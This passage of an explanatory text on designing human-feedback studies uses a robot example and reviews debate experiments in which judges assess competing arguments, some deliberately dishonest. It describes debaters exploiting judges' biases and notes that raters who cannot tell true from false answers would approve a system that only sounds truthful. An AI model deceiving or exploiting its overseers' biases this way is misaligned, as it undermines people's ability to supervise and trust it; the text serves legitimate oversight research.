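In the last study, owners teach the robot to clear their own tables. No reward is assigned, so researchers can't mark answers right or wrong. Instead, they check whether owners answer repeated questions consistently, whether the method predicts answers held back from training, and whether owners approve of the result. A useful control is to have each owner compare two unlabeled robots, one trained on their own labels and one trained on another owner's. If 21 of 30 owners prefer the robot trained on their own labels, chance is an unlikely explanation ($p \approx 0.04$). If only 15 do, either the method failed to learn how owners' wishes differ or their wishes didn't differ.

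Failures at each stage have different causes and call for different repairs:

| Stage | The instructions are at fault if | The interface is at fault if | The method is at fault if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | – | – | The robot fails with perfect labels, or needs more accuracy than people could plausibly give |
| 2. People, early clips | People get obvious pairs wrong, and a clearer guide fixes it | People know the goal but miss differences that a replay reveals | Well-instructed people with a better screen still fall below 80%, or need 40 seconds a pair, which is 3 hours 20 minutes in all |
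| 3. Late clips | People keep using criteria that suited the clumsy robot, and new guidance fixes it | Slow motion or a close-up restores accuracy | People still miss differences that matter |
| 4. End-to-end test | Robots reliably pursue a goal that differs from the assigned one in the same way | Labels are less accurate than in Stage 3 because of long waits or a confusing live screen | Accurate labels produce a robot no better than random labels or the baseline do |
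| 5. Real use | Owners disagree about what "better" covers, and specific questions fix it | Owners using their phones do worse than participants did on a large screen | Owners' answers don't repeat, or they like a stranger's robot as much as their own |

If a method passes the first four stages and fails only Stage 5, people can apply a goal they are given, but the method can't learn their own goals. The company could still use it with trained raters who follow a written standard.

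### Testing with people in the machine's place

Stage 3 needs behaviour from a capable system, which sometimes doesn't exist yet. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed that people should play its part. Researchers in human-computer interaction had long done something similar by hiding an operator behind a supposedly automatic machine, but here everyone would know that the "machine" was a person. Irving and Askell argued that some problems with human judgement appear only in realistic tasks, such as discussing questions of value in ordinary language. AI systems couldn't yet do this well, but Irving and Askell saw no reason to delay the studies until they could.

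Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn to win, so the method depends on the most convincing argument being an honest one. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths and biases. A judge willing to change their mind could reach answers they wouldn't have found alone, while a judge with strong biases would reward the debater who exploited those biases. They suspected that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but called this an intuition.

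A test of the premise would have two people debate a question while a third judges. The experimenter has to know the right answer without the judge knowing it. The wrong answer has to be plausible, the debaters have to know more than the judge, and the judge has to be able to check a few facts. Nothing in the debaters' manner, such as a long pause, should reveal which one is lying.

*AI Safety via Debate* describes an informal test in which two people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. Only the debaters saw the photograph, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw rectangles that they drew on the picture and, at the end, a single pixel from each debater. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast. An AI system might not have that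 difficulty, so the honest debater's wins might not carry over to machines.

In another trial, a layperson judged a debate on a question in theoretical computer science and chose the dishonest debater because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. If the researchers had recorded only the verdict, they would have attributed the error to the judge's reasoning instead of a failure of communication.

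### What later judges of debates got right

In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges read one argument for each of two answers to a question about a story. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments by paid writers. Neither format made judges more accurate than they were without the arguments.

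*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used members of a university debating team as debaters, and judges saw only the short quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal. It compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models, gives the results for that study's human judges.

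*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used real claims about COVID-19 and judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific topics and arranged for about half of its judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

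| Study | Debaters | Compared with | Correct in the comparison | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Paid writers | The story and quotations, without arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Student debaters and researchers | One expert | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Language models | One AI adviser | 60.0% | 70.1% |
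| Carro and colleagues | Language models | One AI adviser | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate worked best when the debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could look through the passage for a few minutes, so they had less to learn from the arguments. The comparison with a single expert also overstates debate's advantage, because that expert misleads the judge half the time. Michael and colleagues call this setup a worst-case version of RLHF, and an ordinary assistant would be right more often.

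Several of these judges wouldn't meet the table-clearing robot's 80% requirement. The 57.6% is especially weak. It was a significant rise from the same judges' 41.3% before the debate ($p = 0.028$), but the percentages imply about 92 judges, so the 95% interval for the final figure is roughly 47% to 68%. Since they were choosing between two statements, they may have done no better than guessing. Pooling helped. When groups voted, with more confident judges counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

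Rahman and colleagues found that the advantage of debate over a single adviser was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs. For sceptical judges it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Mainstream judges were talked out of a correct answer in 23% of their sessions with a single adviser and 9% of their debates.

The human stand-ins were a poor guide to the AI systems of the time. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate no longer did better than a single expert. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. The later studies, with other models, did find an advantage for debate, so the experiment with people may have anticipated later systems, as Irving and Askell intended. But researchers can't tell from a study with stand-ins when, or whether, real systems will behave the same way.

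The threshold that Irving and Askell worried about is still a concern. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: an early claim repeated as an anchor, a logical fallacy, jargon or extra length. Judges moved 8.6 points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device also swayed at least one of six language models, so this estimate does not cover devices that swayed none of them. Only 30% of judges correctly spotted which side used the device, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%).

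### Decisions to make before the first participant arrives

The debate studies also show that design choices can change a result. Kaufmann and colleagues list the main ones for feedback studies: who takes part, what the guidelines contain, question order, pay and quality checks.

Participants may be anyone from the designers of a task to crowd workers who have never labelled anything. The studies that Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed generally had fewer than 20 raters, and many papers didn't report who the raters were. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that researchers labelling for their own model are likely to be keener than paid raters. If the robot company tests its own engineers, it will learn little about owners. Misunderstandings are easier to correct when the study is run in person. Online participants may be distracted, for example by television, although the evidence that distraction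 harms survey answers is mixed.

A pilot should settle the details that researchers can't guess in advance. Parrish and colleagues gave 32 judges a trial without a time limit. They kept only the better-performing half for the main experiment and used those judges' times to set a limit of five minutes per judgement. Michael and colleagues also ran pilots, but they added the single-expert comparison four months into data collection, when the judges had more practice. They acknowledge that they didn't perfectly control the conditions. The pilot for the robot should include every comparison group from the start.

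The examples in the instructions can influence people's answers. Kaufmann and colleagues report that guidelines generally improve labels, but warn that the first examples may anchor later judgements. The company could check this by randomly splitting the participants in half, giving each half different examples, and comparing their answers.

The order in which people see clips can distort their judgements. After a terrible clip, a mediocre one may look good (a contrast effect), or the bad impression may carry over to it (assimilation). Randomising the order for each person stops either effect from favouring one kind of clip. The detective study shows why the order also has to vary within each item. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But this side always spoke first in debates about two of the stories and always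 second in debates about the other two. The 22-point gap could therefore come from speaking order or from two stories being easier, and only swapping the speakers within each story would show which.

Pay affects what people report. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, several studies found no gain in quality from performance bonuses. Researchers can still use a score to encourage honest confidence. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard by

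$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of extra rounds they asked for. A judge who is 80% sure and says so can expect a score of −0.72 before the penalty for extra rounds. If the judge claims to be 99% sure, the expected score falls to −1.34, because being wrong at 99% costs so much. Honesty is the best strategy.

Payoffs can also change accuracy figures without changing anyone's judgement. Parrish and colleagues first rewarded judges for answering whenever they were at least 60% sure, then raised the threshold to 75%. Among judges who read one round of arguments, the share who declined to answer rose from 7% to 26%, correct answers fell from 73% to 61%, and wrong ones fell from 20% to 13%. Researchers can't compare two studies of a method if people lose less by skipping hard pairs in one than in the other.

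Researchers need to write down their rules for excluding participants before the data arrive. Suppose 25 people in Stage 2 average 82% and five average 58%. The whole group averages 78% and fails, but it would pass if researchers decided afterwards to exclude the five because they "weren't trying". Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues registered their plan publicly in advance and excluded 31 of their 400 participants for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Neither rule depended on whether people had found the culprit. For the robot, researchers could exclude people who fail questions about the goal, but not people who score badly on the clips.

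Researchers also have to decide whether each person should see one condition (a between-participants design) or several (within-participants). Carro and colleagues showed each judge one debate, so that nothing learned in one could influence another, which took 507 people. They had calculated before the study that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized effect. Even so, the 9-point gap between judges of debates and judges of a single adviser could easily be due to chance, and the two groups had started 10 points apart. Rahman and colleagues had each judge take part in several sessions, which gave them 896 sessions from 68 people. If $\rho$ were 0.1, their 448 debates would provide as much information about average accuracy as about 250 independent ones.

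A within-participants design suits the early and late clips in Stage 3. It also suits Stage 4, where each participant can provide both comparisons and demonstrations, with a random half giving the demonstrations first. Each version of the instructions needs its own group of participants, because people who have read the clearer version will remember it when they read the other.

### How much proof is enough?

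Requiring all five stages would have delayed some of the most successful methods in AI. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an early language-model experiment in which hired raters agreed with the researchers on 38% of sentiment questions and 46% of summaries, and the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time. These figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's later 73%, because agreement by chance depends on how many options people choose from, but all of them are well short of full agreement. Liu, Shi and Sun call the feedback used in RLHF noisy, subjective and varied between annotators, but still credit the method with practical success. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a method will fail. Testing people in isolation can also miss ways in which their feedback helps. In Christiano and colleagues' racing task, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one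 trained on simulated labels because people gave it credit for progress.

Others argue that researchers should first show that the labels measure what they are supposed to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues make this argument about annotators' preferences. Michael and colleagues' argument about RLHF suggests that a successful product can't show this, because annotators who can't tell true answers from false ones will also approve of a system that only sounds truthful.

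The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the answer depends on whether anyone can check the finished system without relying on its raters. Anyone can count the glasses the robot breaks. If it breaks few and clears tables as owners want, it doesn't matter much that they disagreed about some clips, so the company could go straight from Stage 1 to Stage 4 and return to the middle stages only if the robot fails. Errors in a long legal analysis are harder to count, and an end-to-end test would use the same kind of judgement that trained the system, so the evidence has to come from Stages 2 and 3, on questions with known answers.

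Irving and Askell recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows, but the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. They say it is an open problem whether people who judge well in one domain also judge well in another. Until researchers test this, success on questions with known answers supports using the method on similar questions, but it remains uncertain whether the method works on harder ones.

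In a case like the robot's, cost is not a good reason to skip the early stages. The short test in Stage 2 takes 8 hours of participants' time in total and the long one takes 60. Together they cost about \$1,200 at the \$18 an hour that Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues paid. If a method needs tens of thousands of labels, though, its designers may only be able to afford a sample of the work.

Researchers can also run fewer stages if they limit their claims accordingly. With only Stage 1, they can claim that an algorithm learns faster from simulated feedback. To claim that people can teach a robot this way, they also need Stages 2 to 4, and to claim that owners can teach it what they want, they need all five.
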